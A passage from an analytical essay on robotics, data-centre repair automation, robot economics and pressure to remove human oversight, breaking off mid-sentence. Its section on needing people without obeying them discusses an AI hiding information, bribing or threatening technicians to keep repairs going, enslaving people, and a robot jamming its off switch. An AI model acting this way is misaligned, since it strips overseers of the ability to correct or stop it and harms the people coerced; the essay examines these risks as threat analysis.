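Lee is more convincing about present hardware, given how quickly robot hands wear out. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that nearly all the visible progress in AI is in work done on a computer, while progress in robots mostly appears in test facilities and demo videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. It's less clear that Lee will still be right in 2036. Cotra's forecast assumes large increases in AI's general intelligence, and the same increases could help engineers design a hand that lasts. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades.

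### How many people are enough?

How many people an AI needs may be a better thing to watch than whether it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. An AI that needed only a few thousand would still depend on people, but that dependence would give everyone else much less protection.

Cotra and Lee discuss how such a society might work. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them where to go and what to pick up, so they wouldn't need to be experts. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the remaining jobs. Lee thinks that is far too few people because the jobs are so spread out. For example, somebody has to climb a telephone pole,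 crawl under a floor to connect fibre, or be at a mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck.

Globaia's map gives some support to Lee. It lists 394 real-world sites, so ten people at each would come to nearly 4,000, not counting those who maintain the roads, farms and power lines that serve the sites. But the map counts stages and sites rather than workers. Cotra wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI, and how that number changes each year, but nobody has counted this yet.

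### Automating the repairs

Fewer people will be needed if companies automate maintenance, and they have begun trying to do so in data centres, the buildings full of computers that run large AI models. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe Microsoft's prototypes and set out five levels of automation. At level 0, technicians do everything by hand. At level 1, they operate machines that help them. At level 2, robots do specialised tasks under supervision or by remote control, and at level 3, they do whole tasks with little supervision. At level 4, they do every repair in the building without supervision.

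Microsoft's prototypes were between levels 2 and 3. One pulls out a transceiver (the plug that connects a fibre-optic cable to a computer) and pushes it back in, the usual first fix for a bad connection. Another cleans the end of the cable and checks it with a camera. It can inspect eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, but it calls for a human when it can't confirm that a fibre is clean. Hong and colleagues wrote that people still did most data centre repairs by hand, and that a fully self-maintaining data centre was "many years away".

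Two years later Meta was testing robots on similar jobs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes two-armed machines that swap network cables in Iowa and others that restart servers or reseat components. The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require, and the cameras on its inventory robots can't tell green lights from red ones. One worker guessed that a successful cabling robot, which doesn't exist yet, could remove up to 80 percent of the work in some jobs. Even with 80 percent of the work removed, half the robots in a fleet like the one above would still stop within six months.

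Meta also says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year. So its dependence on people may be growing even as it tries to automate particular jobs.

The incentive to keep trying is strong. Hong and colleagues argue that repairs that take a technician hours or days might take a robot minutes, and the owner could then buy less backup equipment. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* extends the goal to the whole life of the hardware, from assembling the racks to taking them apart. At level 4, designers could also stop leaving room for people and pack the machines more tightly. Technicians might then be unable to take the work back because they couldn't reach the machines.

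Repair robots also need repairs. Hong and colleagues want to avoid simply turning data centre technicians into robot technicians. They prefer small robots that share common parts, partly because these are easier to fix than one large humanoid.

In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that a one-megawatt data centre in orbit would need about 400 repairs and replacements a year. Most would be planned upgrades, with about 70 due to breakdowns or worn-out parts. Robots would do the work, including rescuing other robots, and fewer than one job in a thousand should need outside help. The station would still need roughly 5 to 9 tonnes of new hardware and supplies from Earth each year. At the same rate, a thousand-megawatt station would have about 400,000 jobs a year, and if one in a thousand needed outside help, that would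 be 400 a year. In Turyshev's cost model, stations have resident staff once they reach a size somewhere between several hundred and a thousand megawatts.

In practice, automation also leaves the difficult cases to people. In the "robot factory" that *ROSA* (2026) describes, fleets of general-purpose robots do known tasks and human operators handle the exceptions. Robots are also helping to build AI's power supply. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports on machines working on solar power for a Meta data centre. These robots are useful tools, but they are far from building more robots on their own.

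### Needing people without obeying them

The argument that AI wouldn't destroy the people it needs is a reply to the fear that AI could kill everyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that the AI would not survive either, because the power grid would fail and nobody would make new chips.

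This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it lasts. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not mind dooming itself, but thinks it would also have less reason to seize power. One commenter complained that the post exaggerates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously considers how the AI might solve them. That criticism is fair on the details, but it's hard to see a quick way around having to replace the whole chip industry.

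The bigger problem is that an AI can need people without obeying them, just as farmers need their cows but don't take orders from them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need independent robots to rule a world without people, but could rule a world with people in it by enslaving them. Dependence on human maintenance is therefore much better protection against extinction than against loss of control.

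Dependence on human maintenance may make some kinds of bad behaviour more likely. If a system has an open-ended goal, a technician who refuses to repair it can stop it from pursuing that goal, just as an off switch can. Keeping the technician at work therefore becomes an instrumental goal. The system could do this honestly, by being useful, but it could also hide whatever would make people stop the repairs, or bribe or threaten them. None of this applies to a delivery cart whose software doesn't plan around technicians.

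AI Impacts replies that people with the relevant skills live all over the world, so enslaving or persuading all of them would be much harder than winning over a small group. That is true while they number in the tens of millions, but Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. They might not even know they were helping an AI take over, and most of them could simply be doing their jobs.

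AI Impacts also expects a warning, because an AI would be gambling if it killed everyone before testing whether it could run a power grid or make chips. Such tests would be easier to detect than hidden intentions, but they might not look suspicious. Microsoft and Meta are already paying for robots to learn data centre repair for ordinary business reasons. If an AI later used those robots for its own ends, they would already have been tested.

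Governments could respond by holding back this kind of automation on purpose. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair, making spare parts and finding raw materials. He suggests that people might delay them to keep their bargaining power, but warns that this could entrench a conflict with any AI that was meant to preserve itself. (Yamakawa also estimated that complete independence could take over a century, but the estimate came from asking chatbots to rate each technology, so it deserves little weight.)

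### Would anyone stop the repairs?

Technicians usually work for the robots' owner. If the owner is happy with what the robots are doing, cutting off maintenance requires the technicians to refuse orders or a government to step in.

Technicians can check a bad owner by refusing to make repairs, as long as the owner needs many of them. The illustrative fleet of 10,000 robots has about 200 breakdowns a day. If a mechanic can do four repairs a day, the owner needs 50 mechanics, and some of them may object to repairing robots that fire on crowds. If robots fix 99 percent of the failures, only two repairs a day are left for humans. One mechanic can do those, and a dictator would find it much easier to keep one mechanic loyal than 50.

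Withholding repairs becomes even harder if everyone relies on the machines. Suppose the fleet delivers a city's groceries. After 35 days without repairs, half the robots have stopped, and so have half the deliveries. Food deliveries keep falling as more robots fail, and people can't wait a year for the last seven to stop. Technicians also can't always choose who suffers. If they refuse to mend a fibre-optic cable that carries instructions to dangerous robots, they may also cut off the hospital at the other end of it. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay about AI's reliance on chip factories, concludes that neither an advanced AI nor people could safely break off the relationship, since the AI would need a working economy and people would need help with the economic crisis it had caused.

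People could keep the option open by staying able to do the work themselves, but they will lose their skills if they don't use them. Lee's story about the vanished chip workers also applies with the roles of people and machines reversed. If machines learn what the Taiwanese engineers know and the engineers retire, people will have only the textbooks to work from.

Somebody would have to pay to prevent that. In Turyshev's model of an orbital data centre, human staff are justified only when the time they save and the extra problems they can fix are worth more than the cost of supporting them. A company on Earth would probably make a similar calculation, and it would have no reason to count how much everyone else benefits from having mechanics who can walk out.

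## Do task-specific robots make better business than general ones?

Companies buy robots to get work done cheaply, and few will pay extra for one that is easier to control. They will choose narrow robots without persuasion if those are also the better buy. But if general robots earn more, people who want robots to stay narrow will be asking companies to give up money.

Engineers design a task-specific robot's body and software for one job, and a general-purpose robot's body and software for many. The best-known general-purpose robots are humanoids, which have roughly human bodies so that they can work in places and use tools designed for people.

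### Dishwashers and parcel sorters

*Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) compares a humanoid that washes dishes with a dishwasher. The dishwasher costs about $1,000, while a typical humanoid at the time cost $50,000 to $250,000, because each extra joint, sensor and motor adds to the price. The dishwasher is also faster. Its designers could have it spray hot water around a closed box because they didn't have to copy what a person does at a sink.

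Moulin, who runs the warehouse robot maker Exotec, thinks the same reasoning applies to warehouses. They are orderly and the same tasks recur all day, so engineers can redesign the work around the machine. Even if an owner bought humanoids that were faster and cheaper than human pickers, the next improvement would still have to come from specialised equipment.

Specialised robots sort parcels faster than humanoids do. Edwards (2026) reports in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that the best humanoid demonstrations reach around 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised sorting robots make between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, depending on the job.

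Uptime, the share of the day a robot spends working, matters as much as speed. A fixed arm can draw power from the wall, but a walking robot has to carry a battery. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled ones for 10 to 20. Beijing's 2028 target for humanoids is at least four hours. A humanoid that handled 1,000 parcels an hour and charged for two hours after every four hours of work would get through 16,000 a day. A sorter that made 2,000 picks an hour for 20 hours, with four hours left for cleaning and repairs, would handle 40,000.

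A narrow job also makes a robot easier to certify. Testing a box-unloading arm with its heaviest box at top speed covers much of what the arm will ever do. A robot that carries both boxes and soup needs tests for each, and its owner may then give it a third job that nobody tested. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, says AI-driven autonomy makes testing and human oversight much more complex, according to The Robot Report. The federation wants humanoids to meet international safety standards and clear rules on liability to be set.

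Liability should be simpler for a narrow machine because fewer people influence what it does. If a sorter breaks someone's arm, the fault probably lies with the maker, the installer or the warehouse. With a general-purpose robot, it might also lie with the company that supplied the AI model or the person who gave the instruction, and each of them can blame the others.

### Which robots are already at work?

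In 2026 Epoch AI assessed how well the best autonomous robots do 14 tasks. It left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, including most factory arms. For each task it looked at reliability, speed, cost and whether a robot could cope with unfamiliar objects and places. It then put the task in one of five categories.

| Category | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
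| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do it in the real world, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
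| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially, with proven economic value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; manoeuvring underwater |

Amazon's Vulcan arm is one reason picking is in the top category. Epoch AI found it close to human speed on each operation, and faster over a long period because it runs without breaks. It can hardly move from its spot, and it works in an area without people. Epoch AI counts both as limitations, but keeping people out presumably makes the arm much easier to certify.

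Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto conveyor belts, including in Gap's warehouses, and appears to be faster than people. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. Once an employee brings it to the right container, it works on its own. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots like these succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent.

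Package sorting is only in the middle category. Figure AI filmed its humanoid sorting packages for an hour without cuts. The robot handled cardboard boxes quickly and plastic packages gently, and turned them to expose their barcodes. Figure AI claimed 95 percent accuracy. Epoch AI judged the robot to be about four times slower than an average worker and knew of no real deployment.

Raising a robot's accuracy from 95 to 99.9 percent cuts its mistakes by a factor of 50. At 1,000 packages an hour, it would make one mistake an hour instead of 50. Edwards thinks one person could supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens. If every mistake needed attention, a person supervising 50 robots would have to step in 50 times an hour at 99.9 percent accuracy, which is just about manageable, but 2,500 times an hour at 95 percent.

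Some robots may be in commercial use because their work is easier, rather than because they are specialised. Picking is easier than cooking, and a warehouse owner can arrange the whole building to suit the robot. Epoch AI says that no approach yet makes robots reliable enough for the hardest tasks.

Humanoids have also begun to do some difficult factory work. The battery maker CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs, which is hard for robots because the cables twist and sag. CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. But it is using a general-purpose body for a narrow job. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the federation says that most current uses of humanoids are similarly specialised and that people often have to operate the robots remotely.

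### Sales and prices in late 2026

Factories still buy far more conventional robots than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record number in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, up 11 percent, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

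Many of these machines are less specialised than they look. Captions in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) describe the same model of arm, the UR5e, finishing wooden cutting boards in one workplace and moving lab samples in another. The arm is fairly general hardware, and an engineer makes it task-specific by adding a tool and a program.

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth. These counts are rough, and for the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

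Only about 4,000 of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research (2026) counted in that half-year went to factories and warehouses. If industrial robot sales are on track to meet the federation's forecast, factories installed about 80 industrial robots for every humanoid that went to a factory or warehouse.

However, humanoid sales are growing much faster. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecast in April that makers would ship 510,000 humanoids in 2030. By September it had raised the forecast to over 750,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). That is nearly as many as the industrial robots the federation expects factories to install in 2029.

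Most humanoids still go to research and education, performances and data collection, though IDC found that their combined share fell from about 84 percent in 2025 to 69 percent in the first half of 2026. Some humanoid makers say they are already profitable, according to Fortune (2026). But a university may buy a humanoid to study it rather than to save on labour, so a maker can be profitable before its robots are worth using in a factory. The federation still sees a "lack of a strong business case, particularly in industrial settings".

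Specialised robots don't always cost less to buy than general ones. Epoch AI lists Unitree's G1, a small humanoid, at $13,500. It lists 1X's Neo at $20,000, or $500 a month, and the Figure 03 at $130,000. All three cost far less than Stretch.

Humanoids and industrial robots also have similar average prices. Based on IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, nearly 25,000 humanoids were worth over $740 million, or about $30,000 each. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a record year of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, or $28,000 to $31,000 per robot, depending on whether the year was 2024 or 2025. But small humanoids for shows and classrooms probably lower the humanoid average, and factory arm buyers must also pay for a gripper, safety fencing and programming before they can use the arm.

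Edwards reports that one leading developer put the cost of its humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. Before power and repairs, a $300,000 robot that lasts five years would cost $30 an hour if it worked one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, or about $8 an hour if it worked 20 hours every day. An expensive humanoid therefore suits only a business that runs almost round the clock, and Edwards points out that such a business could spend the same money on a specialised system that handles more and pays off sooner.

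### Twenty million parcels

Whether a dedicated machine pays off depends largely on how many items it will handle. Suppose it costs *F* more to set up than a general-purpose robot, because engineers have to design a gripper, rearrange the conveyors and test the line. It then saves *s* on every item. After *N* items it has saved *s* × *N*, so it comes out ahead when:

**N > F / s**

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $200,000 and that a humanoid and a dedicated sorter each cost $20 per hour of work, including power, repairs and a share of the purchase price. A humanoid that makes 1,000 picks an hour then costs 2 cents per parcel, and a sorter that makes 2,000 costs 1 cent, so *s* is 1 cent. The sorter pays off after $200,000 / $0.01 = 20 million parcels, which takes 500 days at a centre that sorts 40,000 parcels a day.

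Changing the numbers can reverse the result:

| Situation | Extra set-up cost | Saving per item | Items a day | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sorting centre | $200,000 | 1 cent | 40,000 | 500 days |
| Small warehouse | $200,000 | 1 cent | 1,000 | 55 years |
| Five different products, each with its own machine | $1 million | 1 cent | 10,000 in total | 27 years |
| Large centre, if humanoids cost $15 an hour | $200,000 | 0.5 cents | 40,000 | 1,000 days |
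| Large centre, if humanoids cost $10 an hour | $200,000 | None | 40,000 | Never |
| Small warehouse with a cheaper set-up | $20,000 | 1 cent | 1,000 | 5.5 years |

Moulin says most makers of purpose-built robots promise that customers will recover their money in about five years. With the costs in the top row, a customer would need to handle nearly 11,000 items a day to break even that quickly. Handling more kinds of items makes this harder, because each new kind may need its own machine and another $200,000.

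The job also has to last long enough for the robot to pay for itself. If the large centre changed its packaging after a year and had to scrap the sorter, the sorter would have saved only $146,000 of the $200,000. The owner of a general-purpose robot could give it another job. Some companies already pay for this flexibility. Staples Canada, for example, replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

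Set-up costs may also fall. The federation expects easier programming and installation to bring in new kinds of customers, and one of its photo captions describes a welding arm in a family factory with two workers. Lower set-up costs would help narrow machines compete for smaller jobs, where general-purpose robots otherwise have the advantage.

### Kitchens, building sites and small firms

The dishwasher comparison is less convincing in practice, because somebody has to load the dishwasher. Figure AI has shown a humanoid robot that puts in the dishes, adds detergent and starts the wash, though it is about 40 percent slower than a person and can't yet handle forks or knives. A home has dozens of small jobs like this, and few families would buy a separate machine for each or have room for them all.

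Speed matters less at home too, since a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time. Epoch AI thinks a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. The average professional cleaning visit in the US costs $175, so a family that pays for one every week would recover the price in just over two years. No robot can replace those visits yet, but cleaning and lawn-mowing robots, which are among the narrowest household machines, already have a $10 billion market.

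The US is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, and the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. Builders use specialised robots for single steps such as bricklaying and surveying, but a building site changes every day, so engineers can't arrange it around a machine as they would a warehouse. A robot that could move between jobs would be worth a lot to builders, but it would be very hard to build.

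Small firms might benefit sooner. In three months, a DYNA Robotics robot at a commercial laundry folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients, and 99 percent passed the quality check. At that rate, about 2,200 towels a day, a dedicated machine with the costs in the table's top row would take 25 years to pay off. DYNA has also shown its software folding shirts, so the laundry might eventually use a similar robot for more kinds of work, though DYNA's commercial work so far is limited to simple, uniform items.

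Mass production could make humanoids competitive in larger businesses as well. In the table, halving a humanoid's hourly cost removes the sorter's entire advantage, even though the humanoid is half as fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* says that growing production capacity will probably lower manufacturing costs from 2026. It also predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. That looks optimistic, because factories and warehouses took only 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

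Cheaper motors and sensors would make specialised robots cheaper too. Many of the cheapest humanoids come from China, so trade policy could keep prices high elsewhere. Edwards mentions that the US communications regulator recently moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

Many people who advise on this question sell the robots they recommend. Moulin's company makes specialised warehouse robots. Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems, and chose parcel sorting as the example without naming the machines compared. Much of the evidence for humanoids comes from their makers' videos. Epoch AI doesn't sell robots, but it had to rely on many of these demonstrations. Edwards predicts that Tesla's experience with mass production will bring humanoids to viable prices. This prediction is a little more persuasive because Edwards sells a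 competing product.

### Cheaper is not the same as safer

An owner gives up little or nothing by using a narrow robot for a large, steady job. A rule against general-purpose robots in parcel-sorting centres would therefore cost very little today. The same rule for homes or building sites would cost much more if capable general-purpose robots became available, because specialised machines leave much of the work there undone.

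But cheap narrow robots won't necessarily drive out general ones. A warehouse could use sorters for most of its parcels and a few humanoids for odd jobs. Even if general-purpose robots sold only a twentieth as many units as the federation expects for industrial robots in 2029, that would be about 40,000 a year. Having five million factory arms as well would not make those general-purpose robots safer.

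A specialised machine can also have an open-ended goal. For example, a sorter's software might plan how to make as many picks as possible. A buyer who chooses the sorter for its speed and price has no particular reason to check how its software treats the off switch. With a narrow robot, as with a general one, the owner may also save money by no longer having people approve its decisions.

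## Will competition push people out of the loop?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect competition to favour AI that acts without waiting for people. Such AI saves the time and cost of human approval, and it becomes more intelligent because a system that can choose its own actions learns better. Gwern uses "tool AI" to mean AI that advises people, not an appliance, but the argument applies to any robot that waits for a person's decision.

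### A six-second check

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a person spends 6 seconds checking a robot's plan and the robot then takes 60 seconds to do the task, for a total of 66 seconds. If engineers make the robot ten times faster, its part falls to 6 seconds, but the check still takes 6, so the total is 12. Output is then 5.5 times what it was, rather than ten times.

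| Robot's speed | Time per task with the check | Gain in output so far | Time per task without the check | Extra output from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 seconds | None | 60 seconds | 10% |
| 2 times faster | 36 seconds | 1.8 times | 30 seconds | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 12 seconds | 5.5 times | 6 seconds | 100% |
| 100 times faster | 6.6 seconds | 10 times | 0.6 seconds | 1,000% |

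Output can't exceed 11 times its original level while the check remains, however fast the robot gets. The owner of the original robot loses little output by keeping the check, but the owner of the robot in the third row could double output by dropping it.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. A firm like this can't be profitable with many people in the loop, so when the software goes wrong, losses mount while staff are still working out why. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that the trading firm Knight Capital got into trouble.

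A warehouse could avoid much of the delay by having a person check the next task while the robot does the current one. This wouldn't work for a taxi at a junction, where the situation changes by the second. Checking ahead wouldn't save any labour either. A person can make 600 six-second checks an hour, enough for about ten of the original robots but only one or two of the faster ones. At $30 an hour, each check costs 5 cents, which is more than the total cost of sorting a parcel in the earlier illustration.

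### Two minutes of help an hour

An owner can save most of this labour by having robots call for help only when they get stuck, as Amazon's Vulcan arm does. If each robot needs two minutes of help an hour, one person can support at most 30 robots. Cutting the help to 12 seconds an hour would raise the limit to 300.

These limits assume that requests arrive with no gaps or overlaps. If all 30 robots needed their two minutes at once, the last would wait 58 minutes. The owner must then employ extra people or make sure the robots can wait safely.

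Driverless taxis already run with little human help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car were on the road, each could get an average of at most 84 seconds of help an hour. The cars were driving over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty.

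The human assistants give advice when a car requests it and do not monitor the cars continuously. The car's software can use or reject the advice. This reverses the arrangement Karnofsky wanted, in which software advises and a person decides.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at once. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

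Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on approval. It said that its confirmation checks dated from early deployment and that it was refining them to suit its current scale, according to the Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). An update would help cars "navigate more decisively" in a power cut. Gwern would predict this change, although the immediate cause was the size of the fleet rather than a faster rival. It may also have been the safer choice, since a car waiting at a junction for an answer can block an ambulance.

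The pressure to take people out of the loop will grow with the fleet. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo kept only 70, each car could get an average of less than 13 seconds of help an hour.

China has moved in the same direction. Its regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, but Human Progress reports that they have loosened this rule. The driverless taxi company Pony.ai reached one operator for every 20 cars and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of 2025, which would leave each car two minutes of an operator's time per hour. On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stalled in Wuhan, and regulators tightened their control of the industry. Caixin Global's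 *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) reports that companies still kept expanding. Pony.ai raised its fleet target for 2026 from 3,000 cars to 3,500.

None of these companies has got rid of people altogether. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven US companies it covered rely on remote assistants. All seven refused to say how often the assistants step in, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the need for them is falling. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Koopman expects driverless taxis to need people "to clean up the loose ends for the foreseeable future".

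Armed forces have made similar savings. *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* describes a 2009 US Air Force planning document that said people would increasingly monitor drones' decisions instead of making them. Having each pilot control several aircraft would cut the pilots needed for 50 continuous patrols from 570 to 150. The US Army still keeps a person in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems. But Modern War Institute's *The system and the singularity* warns that as decisions speed up, commanders have less time to understand a machine's reasoning and feel pressure to decide anyway.

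### Learning by choosing

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. These actions include many that nobody sees, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard case, and which examples to learn from.

For example, suppose a robot needs to find the weakest grip that will hold a box. The answer is between 0 and 100 newtons, and the robot needs it to within 0.1. Testing every grip in steps of 0.1 would take 1,000 trials. If the robot chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 50 newtons, go to 75 if the box slips or 25 if it holds, and keep halving the range. It then needs only 10 trials, because 10 halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result that, on a simple problem, reaching an error of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε)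 if the system chooses them.

For harder skills, a system that can't experiment may learn nothing. A successful grip takes a long sequence of precise movements, so even a large collection of random arm movements would probably not include a successful grip. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts can gradually get closer to success. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

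Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except give advice, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the set open to an agent, and S is the score that each strategy earns, then:

**T ⊆ A, so max S over A ≥ max S over T**

In other words, adding options can't make the best option worse.

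Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and operates long enough to repay the cost of experimenting. The second assumption can be a serious obstacle for robots, because their experiments break things. If a robot ruins 1,000 one-dollar items while learning a method that saves 1 cent per item, it has to handle 100,000 items to recover the loss.

The proof also assumes that the score includes everything people care about. The bolt robot that jammed its off switch scored 98, while the one that left the switch alone scored 95. A robot with more options can score at least as well, as the proof implies, but that is no reason to give it access to the switch.

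A robot's makers can let it try thousands of grips in a laboratory or a simulation, then sell it with fixed software, so the proof also doesn't imply that a robot must experiment on the job. AlphaGo discovered tactics never seen in human games, but it did so only by playing Go. Most of Gwern's examples therefore support giving robots more freedom within a task, which is compatible with keeping them to that task.

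Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, but Gwern makes the more worrying suggestion that it may be a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps whatever increases usage. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and their behaviour feeds back into the system. The system as a whole has something to maximise and a way to experiment, even if nobody designed it as an agent.

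Something similar could happen to household robots. If a company kept whichever software update led the most customers to renew their subscriptions, the robots might gradually become better at making people dependent on them. Each robot would still only fold laundry, but the company would have tuned it towards an open-ended goal that nobody wrote into a program.

### Many services and no single agent

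Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can have very capable AI without building a general agent. In his model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a bounded task, such as recognising objects, planning a route or designing a part. Some of these systems develop new services. People can use them to make any service that doesn't yet exist, so the collection can eventually do anything a general agent could.

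This answers part of Gwern's intelligence argument, because it separates the systems that learn from the systems that do the work. In Drexler's example, a driverless car company gathers experience from every car, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it out, so the cars don't each learn to drive on their own. Suppose each car meets a certain hazard once a year. A fleet of 3,000 will meet it about eight times a day, and if the company can teach all the cars from the first case, nobody needs to help the other 2,999. Drexler concludes that supervision can be practical for a large fleet even if it would be intolerable for a single machine.

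Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant suggests that this works well for common problems, but it works less well for rare ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, now across 15 US cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for. The San Francisco power cut affected many cars within hours, leaving little time to learn from the first ones affected.

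Drexler also disputes the idea that optimising a system makes it more likely to stray from its task. Effort spent on anything outside the task is waste, so developers who want efficiency will remove it. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This seems right when the developers' measure of success matches the task, but when it doesn't, as with subscription renewals, harder optimisation makes the problem worse.

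Drexler agrees with Gwern that competition may push people out of fast decisions, but he disagrees about slow ones. Traders and armed forces that keep people in control of split-second choices may lose to those that don't. But a decision such as whether to open a factory is rarely that urgent. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a manager can choose among them without losing much. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep making the strategic decisions.

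For a warehouse robot, this would mean choosing its own grips while people choose its jobs. The taxis fit this pattern so far, because their software handles junctions while managers decide which cities to enter. The risk is that managers will come to accept the first option on every list because checking the others takes too long, and so will no longer be making the choice in practice.

Drexler doesn't claim that the services model makes AI safe. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he expects general agents to arrive eventually unless people actively prevent it. A system told to make as much money as possible is a particularly difficult case. If a company used such a system to assign tasks to its robots, the system would have an open-ended goal even if every robot's task were bounded.

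### Control without approving every step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. They expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and customers need time to adopt them. They also think that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI.

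Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Gwern, though, about requiring a person to approve every step. They think that usually the person ends up approving steps without checking them, or the product loses to a less safe one. They put more hope in controls such as audits, monitoring, and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when something goes wrong. For example, a person can check a hundred of the day's ten thousand parcels in the evening without slowing the robot down.

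They also think companies have commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Their comparison is with nuclear power, where fear of local accidents provoked a backlash that badly held back the industry. Whether such reasons are enough to keep a person checking depends on how much a mistake costs the company. A check pays for itself when:

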